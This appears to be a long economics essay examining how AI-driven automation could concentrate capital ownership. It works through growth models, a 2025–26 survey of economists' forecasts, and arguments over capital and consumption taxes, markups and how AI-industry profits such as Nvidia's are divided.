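The only figure for how concentrated ownership will be comes from a survey, not a model.

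### What a single household hides

The equations in Korinek and Suh's model include capital and consumption only as totals, so who owns the capital cannot affect output. The forecast would be the same if one person owned every machine and everyone else owned nothing. The model therefore can't show whether ownership would affect output in reality.

This simplification has a reasonable defense. The growth formula above does not include wealth, so a rich household and a poor one with the same impatience and η would both want their consumption to grow by 18 percent a year. If all households had these preferences and could borrow and invest at the same return, total saving would not depend on how wealth was distributed.

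The defense fails if the rich are more patient, if poor households can't borrow, or if some people want wealth for its own sake. Economists who model households with different saving behavior find that ownership can change the growth forecast. Korinek and colleagues adapt their treatment of capital supply from one such model, by Moll and colleagues, but do not track the households.

*GATE* also gives its single household a single pattern of spending, leaving out differences in taste and changes in what people buy as they get richer. So in its model, a shift of income toward people who spend heavily on human services, as in Trammell's example, can't raise the demand for labor.

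In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh give workers different skills instead of assuming they are all alike. A shrinking group of superstars then earns ever-higher wages while most people's labor loses its value.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three types. As AI improves, wages grow faster than GDP for the engineers and researchers who build it. Wages keep pace with GDP for nurses and managers, whose work AI does not replace, and fall for customer service agents and routine coders, who compete with AI directly. The model has no capital, and labor produces the AI, so under competition labor's share of income is always 100 percent. Labor's share can therefore stay stable while some workers suffer large losses.

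Inequality can also enter a forecast as an assumption. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner combine faster productivity growth with greater income inequality, job losses and a higher capital share, and estimate how each combination would affect federal debt. These estimates are useful for budget planning, but they can't show whether inequality would affect growth.

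### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues, several of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed people about growth, labor's share of income and wealth between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

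The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

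In the scenarios, AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do so as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios did not specify how widely companies would use AI. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

The table shows median forecasts for 2050. "Overall" means that respondents used their own expectations about AI progress.

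| | Starting value | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid | AI experts, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

In the rapid scenario, the AI experts expect faster growth than the economists do but a lower median household income. Superforecasters expect 4 percent growth and, unlike the other groups, expect wealth concentration not to exceed the 75 percent that economists forecast overall.

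The economists are very unsure about growth in the rapid scenario. Their median range for 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent, and it is meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the actual result. Karger and colleagues find that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

The sample of economists is small, and only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. The respondents were also younger and more European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and location, which made little difference to the results.

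### Do the answers fit together?

The economists' growth forecasts imply a 2050 GDP of $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion overall, a difference of 25 percent. Multiplying each by its forecast labor share gives labor income of $24.6 trillion and $21.9 trillion. Rapid progress therefore raises labor income by about 13 percent and capital income by 38 percent.

The survey's forecast is better for workers than Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which GDP rises by 32 percent and labor income hardly changes. It is closer to the version of that scenario with unlimited capital, in which labor income rises by 17 percent. The two forecasts are compatible because the survey covers the next 25 years, which is long enough for the capital stock to adjust.

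The wealth forecasts also fit this pattern. If everyone earned the same return and Americans owned all the capital, the richest tenth would receive 80 percent of capital income in the rapid scenario. That would be 44 percent of all income, compared with 37.5 percent in the overall forecast. Their capital income would be 47 percent higher than in the overall forecast, and everyone else's would be 10 percent higher. The median household's income would be 7 percent higher.

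The median incomes are harder to reconcile with growth since 2025. In the rapid scenario, GDP in 2050 is 2.3 times its 2025 level, and total labor income is almost 90 percent higher. Yet the median household's income rises by only 24 percent. Even if the number of households grew by a fifth, labor income per household would rise by more than 50 percent.

Part of the difference could come from rising wage inequality or from employer benefits that household income statistics leave out. But a similar gap appears in the overall forecasts, where labor income rises by about two-thirds and median household income by 16 percent. Respondents may have projected each historical trend separately. The medians also come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one economist's view.

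The economists' answers fit poorly with models of full automation. If AI could do nearly all work cheaply by 2030 and companies used it widely, those models would predict much faster growth by 2050 and a labor share well below 45 percent. The economists expect slow adoption and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. Their forecasts are consistent with either an economy with lasting weak links or the early years of full automation, and they were not asked to choose between the two.

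### From GDP to households

A forecast of labor and capital income can be translated into gains for particular households:

household gain = (share of income from work × labor income gain) + (share from capital × capital income gain).

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labor income rises by 0.5 percent and capital income by 81.4 percent. If a household gets 95 percent of its income from work and 5 percent from capital, its total income rises by about 4.5 percent (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 81.4). If it gets 20 percent from work and 80 percent from capital, its income rises by about 65 percent.

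| Share of household income from capital | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Extreme, if the household owns no extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| 5% | +0.7% | +2.3% | +4.5% | +1.9% |
| 40% | +1.6% | +8.4% | +32.9% | +11.5% |
| 80% | +2.6% | +15.4% | +65.2% | +22.5% |

In the extreme scenario, only households that get about 40 percent or more of their income from capital keep up with GDP. A household with no capital does better in the substantial scenario than in the extreme one, even though GDP rises only a quarter as much.

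The first three columns assume that each household's capital income grows at the national rate. In the last column, the household owns only as much capital as it would have without AI, so its capital income rises by 28 percent. The 95-percent worker then gains less than 2 percent.

These figures also use the average change in labor income. In the extreme scenario, if an accountant keeps their job but takes the average 11.5 percent cut in cognitive wages, a household that gets 95 percent of its income from that job loses about 7 percent of its total income. An electrician's household with the same mix of income gains about 36 percent.

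### How much a dollar is worth

Adding up GDP gives every dollar the same weight, whoever receives it. Economists who want to measure well-being usually give less weight to extra income for people who already have a lot. The utility formula in *GATE* does this:

satisfaction = (consumption^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η).

*GATE* uses this formula to compare one household's consumption at different times. It can also compare different households, if we assume their satisfaction is comparable. When η is 0, an extra dollar counts the same for every household. When η is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and a 10 percent increase in consumption counts the same for every household. A higher η gives even more weight to the poor.

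In a simplified example, ten households have a total income of $100 and consume all of it. Nine get 95 percent of their income from work, and the tenth gets 80 percent from capital. If labor income totals $60, each of the nine has an income of about $5.93 and the tenth has $46.67. In the extreme scenario, the nine gain 4.5 percent each and the tenth gains 65 percent.

The gain in well-being can be expressed as the equal percentage raise for all ten households that would be just as good:

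| η | Value of an extra dollar to the rich household, relative to the others | Equivalent raise for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | About 1/8 | 9.4% |
| 2 | About 1/62 | 5.1% |

Korinek and Suh use an η of 2 for their single household. Applying that value to these ten households reduces a 33 percent gain to 5 percent. How much weight to give the poor is a moral judgment, but any η above zero makes the gain smaller than the rise in total income, because the richest household has the largest percentage gain.

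The gain can become a loss if the nine working households' incomes change by different amounts. Suppose one of the nine loses half its income to unemployment and the other eight gain 11 percent each, so that their combined income is the same as in the previous example. With an η of 1, the equivalent raise falls from 9.4 to 6.9 percent. With an η of 2, it becomes a cut of 1.4 percent, although total income is still 33 percent higher.

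## How saving by a narrow group of owners changes growth and inequality

Owners save very different fractions of their income, but most growth models use a single household with one saving rate. In a fully automated economy, differences in saving affect both who ends up owning the machines and how fast output grows.

### Two groups of savers

Under full automation, capital grows at the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus the depreciation rate, both in total and for each group of owners. Suppose two groups start with equal amounts of capital and have no other source of income. One saves 40 percent of its income and the other 20 percent. Each unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The high savers' capital grows by 0.40 × 0.3 − 0.05, or 7 percent a year, and the low savers' by 1 percent. The economy at first grows 4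 percent a year, the average of the two, but growth speeds up as the high savers own a larger share of the capital. With continuous compounding, the path is as follows.

| Year | High savers' share of capital | Growth of output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 4.9% |
| 30 | 86% | 6.1% |
| 60 | 97% | 6.8% |

After 30 years, output is 4.8 times its starting level. If everyone had saved 30 percent, it would be only 3.3 times that level, so a forecaster who modeled the economy as one household with the average saving rate would underestimate output by 30 percent. The low savers get little of the extra output. Their consumption rises to 1.35 times its starting level, while the high savers' consumption rises to eight times its starting level.

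The economy's initial growth rate also depends on how much of the capital the high savers own at the start. It would be 5.8 percent if they owned 80 percent of the capital and 2.2 percent if they owned 20 percent.

Unequal returns concentrate ownership in the same way. If both groups saved 30 percent of their income but one earned 0.4 per unit of capital and the other 0.2, their capital would again grow by 7 and 1 percent. If large owners earn more because they pick more productive investments, growth rises as their share of capital increases, but if they only take income from smaller owners, growth stays at 4 percent.

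### Why accumulation used to correct itself

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

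In the past, the scarcity of labor limited what owners could gain by accumulating capital. Each extra machine raised wages and reduced what owners earned from every other machine. In the CES economy from the first section, doubling the capital stock lowers owners' total income by 22 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. An individual owner can still gain by saving more, because most of the loss falls on other owners. With an elasticity of 2, the same doubling raises owners' total income by 65 percent.

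Trammell and Patel point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which suggests that labor was the scarce input. Growth in the richest countries has also been roughly steady for centuries, whereas if machines could already stand in for workers, each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently.

Full automation would remove the correction. Even if everyone then faced the same taxes, saved the same fraction and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The coefficient would rise further if some people kept saving more than others, for whatever reason. Large investors also earn higher returns, partly because they can spread the cost of good advice over more money and buy into private companies.

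Fortunes have often ended when an heir spent them. Trammell and Patel expect this to become rarer as people set up trusts that prevent their descendants from spending the capital. A family that did spend its fortune could no longer earn it back by working. Similarly, poor countries could no longer catch up by bringing in machines to make their cheap labor more productive, which is how they have grown quickly in the past.

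In the long run, most capital would belong to people who started out rich, saved the most and took enough risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bankrupt. One reader of the essay replied that capital might not belong to people at all, since AI systems would be better than human investors at choosing which new assets to buy.

### Whether capital can keep growing

The economist Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that easy substitution between capital and labor is not enough to drive labor's share to zero. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, capital must also grow without limit. This requires each new machine to earn enough to cover depreciation and reward its owner for waiting, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that level, perhaps because land runs short, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 60 or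 70 percent. Albrecht adds that the AI policy researcher Séb Krier reached much the same conclusion.

The possibility that owners stop accumulating capital is a good objection to forecasts of a labor share of exactly zero, but it is less reassuring about inequality. Suppose total capital stops growing once the return falls to 4 percent, because even the most patient owners will not save more for less than that. Anyone who needs 5 percent to be willing to save would then spend some of their capital, so ownership can keep concentrating after the total stops growing.

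Albrecht also expects AI equipment to lose value quickly. It might lose 5 percent a year to physical wear and another 20 to 30 percent as better models make it obsolete. If depreciation reaches 30 percent and savers want a 3 percent return, capital has to earn 33 percent a year. In the two-group example, depreciation of only 12 percent would stop even the high savers' capital from growing.

Obsolescence and wear have different effects on growth. Suppose a machine costs $100, produces $30 a year and wears out by 5 percent a year, while the price of an equivalent new machine falls by 25 percent a year. An investor who wants a 3 percent return will wait, because covering that return, the wear and the fall in price takes $33 a year. A year later the same machine costs $75, so the investor needs only $24.75, and the machine still produces $30. Rapid obsolescence can delay investment, but each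 dollar of saving also buys more machines as prices fall. Accumulation stops only if the value of what a machine produces falls as well.

### What a capital tax would do to growth

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They accept that it would slow growth more than a capital tax does today, because lower saving reduces the long-run growth rate in a fully automated economy. It does not do so now, since growth in rich countries depends mainly on labor-saving technology.

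In the two-group example, suppose a yearly tax and transfer keeps the two groups' capital equal. If neither group changes its saving rate, growth stays at 4 percent. After 30 years, output is 30 percent lower than it would have been without the tax, but the low savers own two and a half times as much capital. If the tax leads the high savers to cut their saving rate from 40 to 20 percent, growth falls to 1 percent and the low savers own the same amount of capital as they would have without the tax. With any smaller cut, the low savers own more capital than they would have without the tax.

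Korinek and Suh's growth formula gives an idea of how owners might respond to a tax on capital. With their values for impatience (0.04) and η (2), and the same 0.3 units of output and 5 percent depreciation, growth without a tax is (0.30 − 0.05 − 0.04) ÷ 2, or 10.5 percent a year. An annual tax of 2 percent on capital lowers the return by two percentage points and growth by one. After 30 years, output is about 26 percent lower than it would have been without the tax.

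Albrecht is more concerned about the decades before full automation, when workers still need machines to be productive. If owners insist on the same return after tax, they hold less capital until the return before tax has risen enough to cover the tax. Firms then pay more for capital and less for labor. The easier it is to replace machines with people, the more capital firms give up. He also thinks the proposal contradicts itself, because inequality explodes only if capital responds strongly to returns, while owners bear the tax only if capital responds weakly. A worldwide agreement would prevent owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still consume it.

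This objection is strong during that transition. If the supply of capital were perfectly elastic, workers would lose more in wages than the tax raised, so giving them all the revenue would not make up for the loss. If supply is less elastic, as in Korinek and colleagues' 2030 scenarios, owners bear part of the tax. Once machines and people are perfect substitutes, the wage no longer depends on the amount of capital, so a tax that shrinks the capital stock does not lower the wage. The tax would still reduce growth, but people with little capital could gain from the transfers for a long time.

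A consumption tax would do less damage to growth. In a later note, Trammell and Patel explain that a flat tax on all consumption, with the revenue split equally among everyone, would give people no reason to save less, because they would pay the same rate whenever they spent their money. But large owners could still increase their share of wealth, and Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership itself because it brings political power. Albrecht notes that the economist Basil Halperin also suggests taxing consumption, or a fixed resource such as land. Taxing land would not reduce its supply, but natural resources earn a small share of income, which limits how much such a tax could raise.

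They also favor taxing large inheritances. People seem to care less about what their heirs will receive than about their own future consumption, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore do less to discourage saving than a tax people pay while they are alive.

Capital would also be harder to tax if it grew very fast, because investors could shift their holdings toward low-tax countries more quickly. An investor with equal holdings in two countries could put all new investment in the one with lower taxes. Doubling the holdings there would take about a decade at a 5 percent return, but one year would be enough at a 100 percent return.

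### Higher returns and stalled wages

Moll and colleagues describe how automation can make fortunes larger without making capital grow forever. In their model, households build up wealth until a shock wipes it out. The shock might be a failed business, or an heir who spends everything. The household then starts again with only its wages. Because people keep having to rebuild their wealth out of wages, they hold enough capital only if its return exceeds their rate of impatience:

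return = impatience + (yearly chance of losing a fortune × η × capital's net share of income).

Suppose impatience is 5 percent, the chance of losing a fortune is 4 percent a year and η is 2. If capital receives 20 percent of income after depreciation, the return is 6.6 percent. If automation raises that share to 30 percent, the return rises to 7.4 percent. The wealth of households that avoid the loss, counting the value of their future wages, then grows by 1.2 percent a year instead of 0.8 percent. This difference compounds for as long as a household avoids the loss, so the gap between the rich and the very rich widens.

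Moll and colleagues simulate the automation of routine US jobs since 1980 in a version of the model with riskier investments. In the simulation, their index of top income inequality rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about three-quarters of the increase in the US data. This means that the top 1 percent's share of the income of the top 10 percent rises from about 35 percent to about 45 percent.

A higher return on wealth can make fortunes grow while wages stagnate. In a simpler simulation, capital's share of income rises from 34.5 to 43 percent between 1980 and 2014, and automation makes the affected tasks 30 percent cheaper. Output rises by 11 percent and the return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, but the average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020 and 1 percent lower in the long run. With a representative household, the return would eventually fall back to its old level, investment would grow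 more, and the average wage would rise.

Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest rates on safe government debt fell. This rise fits their account, but other economists attribute the growing gap between these returns and safe interest rates to market power or a stronger preference for safe assets.

In Moll and colleagues' model, automation concentrates ownership, but this concentration doesn't affect output because everyone follows the same saving rule. They write that "macro matters for inequality, but inequality does not matter for macro." They consider this unrealistic but accept it because it makes the model easy to solve.

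How long fortunes last affects output. If people lost their wealth less often, the supply of capital would respond more to its return, and automation would be more likely to raise the average wage. The long-lived fortunes that worry Trammell and Patel would therefore help workers for as long as the economy still needed their labor.

### When wages pay for the next generation's machines

Saving can also fall as income moves from workers to owners. In the simplest overlapping-generations models, people work and save when young and spend their savings when old. Wages fund all new capital, so if automation lowers wages, the next generation has less capital to work with.

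Suppose an economy produces $100 per generation and capital lasts for one generation. Workers receive $60 and save half of it, which pays for $30 of machines, while the old consume everything they have. Automation then raises output from the same machines and workers by 10 percent but lowers labor's share to 45 percent. Workers now earn $49.50 and save $24.75. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, the next generation produces $99, less than before automation, and output eventually settles at $87.

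The outcome depends on who saves. In each row of the table, the economy invests $30 before automation and adopts the same technology.

| Who saves | Output before | Output when automation arrives | Output one generation later | Long-run output | Long-run total wages (60 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers save 50% of wages, owners save nothing | 100 | 110 | 99 | 87 | 39 |
| Everyone saves 30% | 100 | 110 | 116 | 124 | 56 |
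| Workers save 20% of wages, owners 45% of capital income | 100 | 110 | 124 | 143 | 64 |

Automation moves income to owners. When they save the most, this increases investment so much that even total wages end up higher than before automation, but when they save nothing, the same technology makes the economy poorer.

Sachs and Kotlikoff's *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012) describes an economy in which smart machines replace young, unskilled workers but make older, skilled workers more productive. The young earn less, so they invest less in machines and in their own skills, and the next generation starts out with less of both. Sachs and Kotlikoff find that each new generation could be worse off than the one before, until the decline levels off. A suitable policy for sharing income between generations could make all of them better off.

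*Robots Are Us*, by Benzell and colleagues (2015), shows how this can happen when the machines are software. High-tech workers write code, while low-tech workers do jobs that depend on empathy and dealing with people. Code lasts, so the economy needs fewer programmers as the stock of old code grows. Their wages eventually fall, and those of low-tech workers may fall too. The young then save less, the capital stock shrinks, and the economy can end up producing less than before, despite its better technology. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, distinguishes this from an economy that shrinks because too few people can afford its products.

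Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find that small improvements in robots can leave later generations worse off, while large ones make them better off. In the first row of the table, a productivity gain of 17 percent instead of 10 would return long-run output to $100, and a gain of 30 percent would raise it to $126. Robots are also more likely to do harm if people already save little, if workers depend heavily on traditional capital, or if consumers readily switch to goods that robots can make.

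The decline depends on old people consuming most of what they own. If the richest owners invest most of their income, as Trammell and Patel expect, a shortage of machines is unlikely. A shortage of skills could still occur, because owners cannot buy young workers the years of experience they lack.

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study this second problem in *Immiserizing Automation*. Junior jobs teach people the skills they need for senior ones. When firms automate junior tasks, people in careers that depend on experience earn more of their income late in life, so fewer young people choose those careers and the economy later has fewer experienced workers. Long-run output falls if automating the junior tasks saved little money. Yet Asriyan and colleagues find the transition Pareto efficient, meaning that no policy could make some people better off without making others worse off. In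 Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, by contrast, a policy can make every generation better off.

### When owners no longer need workers' savings

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without any saving by workers. They treat AI systems as "artificial labour", which does people's work but can be owned and expanded by investors like capital. Continued automation requires investment to maintain existing machines and AI systems and to automate more tasks. "Breakaway" occurs when saving out of the income from machines and AI covers all of this investment.

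Suppose output is $100 and continued automation requires $20 of investment. If owners save 30 percent of their income, they need an income of about $67 to fund that investment alone, which they have once labor's share falls to about 33 percent. If they save 50 percent, they need only $40, so they could fund it with labor's share as high as 60 percent. Automation could therefore continue without workers' savings while the economy still depends heavily on their labor.

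More automation can bring breakaway closer even if it reduces output. If output falls from $100 to $98 while labor income falls from $40 to $34, owners' income rises from $60 to $64. At a 30 percent saving rate, they now invest $19.20 instead of $18. Edhan and Hellman show that this can happen when AI systems are still scarce compared with human workers. But they assume a required pace of automation, and competing firms normally have no reason to automate a task if that lowers output. The result therefore applies more to automation that a government or a few determined investors push forward.

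Edhan and Hellman assign saving rates to types of income, not to people, so narrow ownership matters in their model only if it changes how much of the income from machines and AI is saved. They cite related work that models unequal owners. Caballero (2026) finds that if richer people save more, a shift toward capital income can sustain itself at a high level of capital. Bond and Kremens (2023) study how unequal access to finance affects the distribution of income as automation becomes nearly complete.

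Breakaway can occur while workers still earn income. AI systems can raise labor income if they complement human workers strongly enough, and people who still have jobs may earn more even as total labor income falls. Because investors expect workers' savings to run out, they may start relying less on those savings before that happens.

### Saving for bad times

Workers who fear that their skills will lose value also have a reason to save, because standard insurance does not cover that risk. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, simulates an economy in which households differ in wealth and move between high and low skill, and firms choose how much to automate. The simulation compares economies that have finished adjusting and does not trace the path between them.

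In an adverse scenario, automation replaces many low-skilled workers and makes moving up to high-skilled work harder and existing equipment obsolete sooner. Compared with no automation, capital is 20 percent lower, output 22 percent lower and household consumption 51 percent lower. Replacing old capital takes 36 percent of output, up from 11 percent. In a more favorable scenario, AI is more productive and old equipment keeps more of its value. Capital is 63 percent higher and consumption 18 percent higher, but low-skilled households with little wealth still consume 17 percent less.

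Ownership cannot explain the difference between Bayraktar's two simulations, because domestic households receive 45 percent of the profits from automation in both, although Bayraktar describes narrow ownership as a feature of the adverse scenario. If AI made it easier rather than harder for people to move into high-skilled work, output in the adverse scenario would be 67 percent higher and capital 42 percent higher with the same amount of automation. Bayraktar places the current US economy near the boundary between the two scenarios, but this placement is rough because there are no direct estimates of how AI affects retraining or the obsolescence of older capital.

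### Owners in another country

A country's residents benefit differently if the owners who save and reinvest live abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a country that owns its AI systems, such as the United States, with one that pays foreign companies to use them, such as the United Kingdom. In the simulation, households spend most of their labor income but save most of their capital income, and some earn persistently higher returns than others.

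In Wossnig's simulation, a wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15 when the owners live in the country. An income tax that pays for a universal basic income leaves it near 0.63, because it does little to change who owns capital. The wealth tax still greatly reduces inequality after allowing for tax avoidance and wealth that moves abroad. The simulation is less useful for judging how much the tax would slow growth. Output always equals what the economy can produce, and extra capital can raise it only up to a limit when tasks done by capital and labor are gross complements. The simulation therefore leaves out the kind of growth that Trammell and Patel expect a capital tax to slow.

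A tax on residents' wealth does not reach owners who live abroad. Wossnig assumes that AI companies collect about an eighth of the United Kingdom's output in license fees. Under that assumption, foreigners gradually come to own about 70 percent of the country's capital stock. If the fees rise as automation spreads, foreigners end up owning almost all of it. GDP would still include everything this capital produced, but most of the income from it would belong to people in other countries.

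## Which owners collect: competitive returns, market power and scarce resources

The capital share combines several kinds of income. A company that rents out delivery vans earns only a competitive return, because anyone can buy more vans and undercut it. A company with a patent or a dominant product can charge well above its costs and earn economic profit, which is income beyond what its labor and capital would earn in a competitive market. The owner of a site with a large power connection collects rent because nobody can quickly create another such site. AI could raise any of these incomes, which go to different people.

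Most growth models use competitive prices throughout, so none of the income in them comes from market power. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, deliberately leave market power unspecified and assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output.

### What a markup does

A markup is the ratio of a product's price to its cost, where cost includes a normal return on the capital used. In a competitive economy with $100 of sales, labor might receive $60 and capital $40. If firms instead charge 1.25 times their costs, $80 of the $100 covers costs. Labor receives 60 percent of that, or $48, capital receives a competitive return of $32, and the remaining $20 is economic profit. The markup reduces labor's share from 60 to 48 percent without any automation.

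US corporate profits rose from 7 percent of gross domestic income in 1980 to 12.1 percent, according to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*. These profits include the normal return on shareholders' capital, so they don't measure how large markups are.

Markups can also lower output, because customers buy less at higher prices and firms then need fewer machines. With a markup of 1.25, firms install a machine only if it adds at least 1.25 times its rental cost to output. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, and owners supply capital only if it earns a fixed return, the capital stock is 31 percent smaller in the long run than it would be without the markup.

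| | Competitive prices | Markup of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $86 |
| Wages | $60 | $41 |
| Competitive return to capital | $40 | $28 |
| Economic profit | $0 | $17 |

Wages fall by 31 percent, more than the drop in labor's share alone would imply. Owners of ordinary machines also lose, and only the owners of firms with market power gain.

A markup on a new technology is less harmful, because customers can keep using the old one. If a contract review costs $100 in wages and an AI company can do it for $20, the company might charge $95. The economy saves $80; the client gets $5 of that and the company gets $75. Output still rises, but a $5 saving gives clients little reason to switch, so adoption may be slow.

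The effect on growth depends on how much of the profit its recipients invest. The fully automated economy from the previous section grows 4 percent a year if everyone saves 30 percent of their income. A markup of 1.25 turns a fifth of output into economic profit. If the recipients invest half of that profit, total saving rises to 34 percent of output and growth to 5.2 percent. If they invest only a tenth, growth falls to 2.8 percent.

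People may also change how much they save, because the markup lowers the yearly income from an extra unit of capital from 0.30 to 0.24. In Korinek and Suh's growth formula, this reduces growth from 10.5 to 7.5 percent. But companies pay for research partly because they hope to earn economic profit, so markups can either raise or lower growth.

### Following a dollar of AI spending

The chip designer Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Of each dollar of revenue, 25 cents covered the cost of the products, 8 cents covered research and other operating expenses, and the remaining 67 cents was operating income. At that rate, operating income would be $310 billion a year, or about 1 percent of US GDP.

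Nvidia's prices are thus about three times its operating costs. Some of the difference is the normal return shareholders need on the company's past investments, rather than economic profit. The reported margins could also change. US regulators have begun an early-stage inquiry into the company's accounting, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026).

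The table follows $100 that a client spends on AI contract reviews. It uses Nvidia's actual margins, but the other amounts are hypothetical.

| | Receives | Pays to suppliers | Keeps for wages, other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| AI laboratory | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Cloud company | $40 | $25 | $15 |
| Nvidia | $25 | $6 | $19, including $17 of operating income |

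Some of this money is labor income, such as the salaries of the application firm's sales staff. The client may gain more than any of the companies. If the reviews used to cost $150, the client saves $50.

The cloud company also takes a risk, because it pays for chips up front and earns the money back over several years. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. At that rate, a cloud company that spends $100 on chips and wants a 10 percent return must earn about $40 in the first year after paying for electricity and other running costs. If demand for AI disappoints, the cloud company loses money on chips that Nvidia has already sold. Nvidia takes risks too, as its supply commitments have grown from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

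Nvidia can earn a high margin without holding back production. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, a lower price would pass the profit to the cloud companies that managed to buy chips, but would not increase output. Nvidia's growing supply commitments suggest it is trying to sell more. Once factories can expand, however, a large markup makes computing power more expensive than it needs to be, which slows automation.

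Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after product costs, to fall from about 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent in the following quarter. It expects revenue of about $130 billion, but that quarter has an extra week, so gross profit per week would stay about the same. Either more expensive components or stronger competition could explain the lower margin.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what AI laboratories can charge. If such a model is good enough for contract reviews, the application firm can run it on the same rented chips and avoid paying the $20 that the laboratory kept. Strong competition among application firms would then lower the client's price from $100 to $80, unless computing power is scarce. In that case, the firms bid up the price of computing power, and the cloud company or Nvidia collects the $20. Free models therefore lower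 prices for users only if the rest of the chain is competitive too. They can also help a chip maker by increasing demand for chips. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share such models.

### How much innovators usually keep

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value they created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. His other estimates range from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. Consumers received most of the rest through lower prices.

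Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profit margins. If innovators kept most of the gains, margins should rise sharply when productivity grows quickly, but they rose only slightly. From this he inferred that innovators kept between 6 and 10 percent of the gains in the first year. He assumed that imitation and better products then erode that share by 20 percent a year, a rate consistent with data on patent renewals. His calculation amounts to

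share kept = first-year share × (discount rate − growth) ÷ (discount rate − growth + erosion rate).

With a discount rate of 10 percent, growth of 3 percent and an average first-year share of 8.3 percent, this is 0.083 × 0.07 ÷ 0.27, or 2.2 percent.

By the same formula, the share of value an AI laboratory keeps depends heavily on how long its lead lasts. Suppose a laboratory initially keeps half of the value it creates. It keeps 2.4 percent of the total value if competitors halve that share every six months, and 25 percent if halving takes ten years.

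Investors can badly misjudge what share of the gains from innovation companies will keep. In the late 1990s, the market value of computer, software and internet companies rose by nearly $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that this increase would have made sense if the companies could keep 90 percent of those gains. If they could keep 7 percent, the increase should have been about $410 billion. He suggested that this mistake contributed to the stock market bubble, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

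AI companies could well keep a larger share of the gains than the historical average. Growiec and colleagues point out that training frontier models is so expensive that a few companies dominate the market. A company with a good model can also quickly run it on all the hardware available, which further pushes the market toward a few winners. They add that AI companies are arguably keeping prices low for now to grow. Nordhaus found information hard to profit from because it is cheap to copy, citing digital encyclopedias as an example. An AI laboratory can avoid this problem by keeping its model on its own servers and selling only access.

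Nvidia's margins are consistent with Nordhaus's estimate, because he measured profit as a share of the value created rather than of revenue. If each dollar spent on chips eventually provided $10 of value, Nvidia's 67 cents of operating income would be about 7 percent of the net gain. Trammell and Patel also note that the profits from a new technology have mostly gone to people other than its developers. Railroads, for example, mainly benefited the people who bought and sold the goods they carried.

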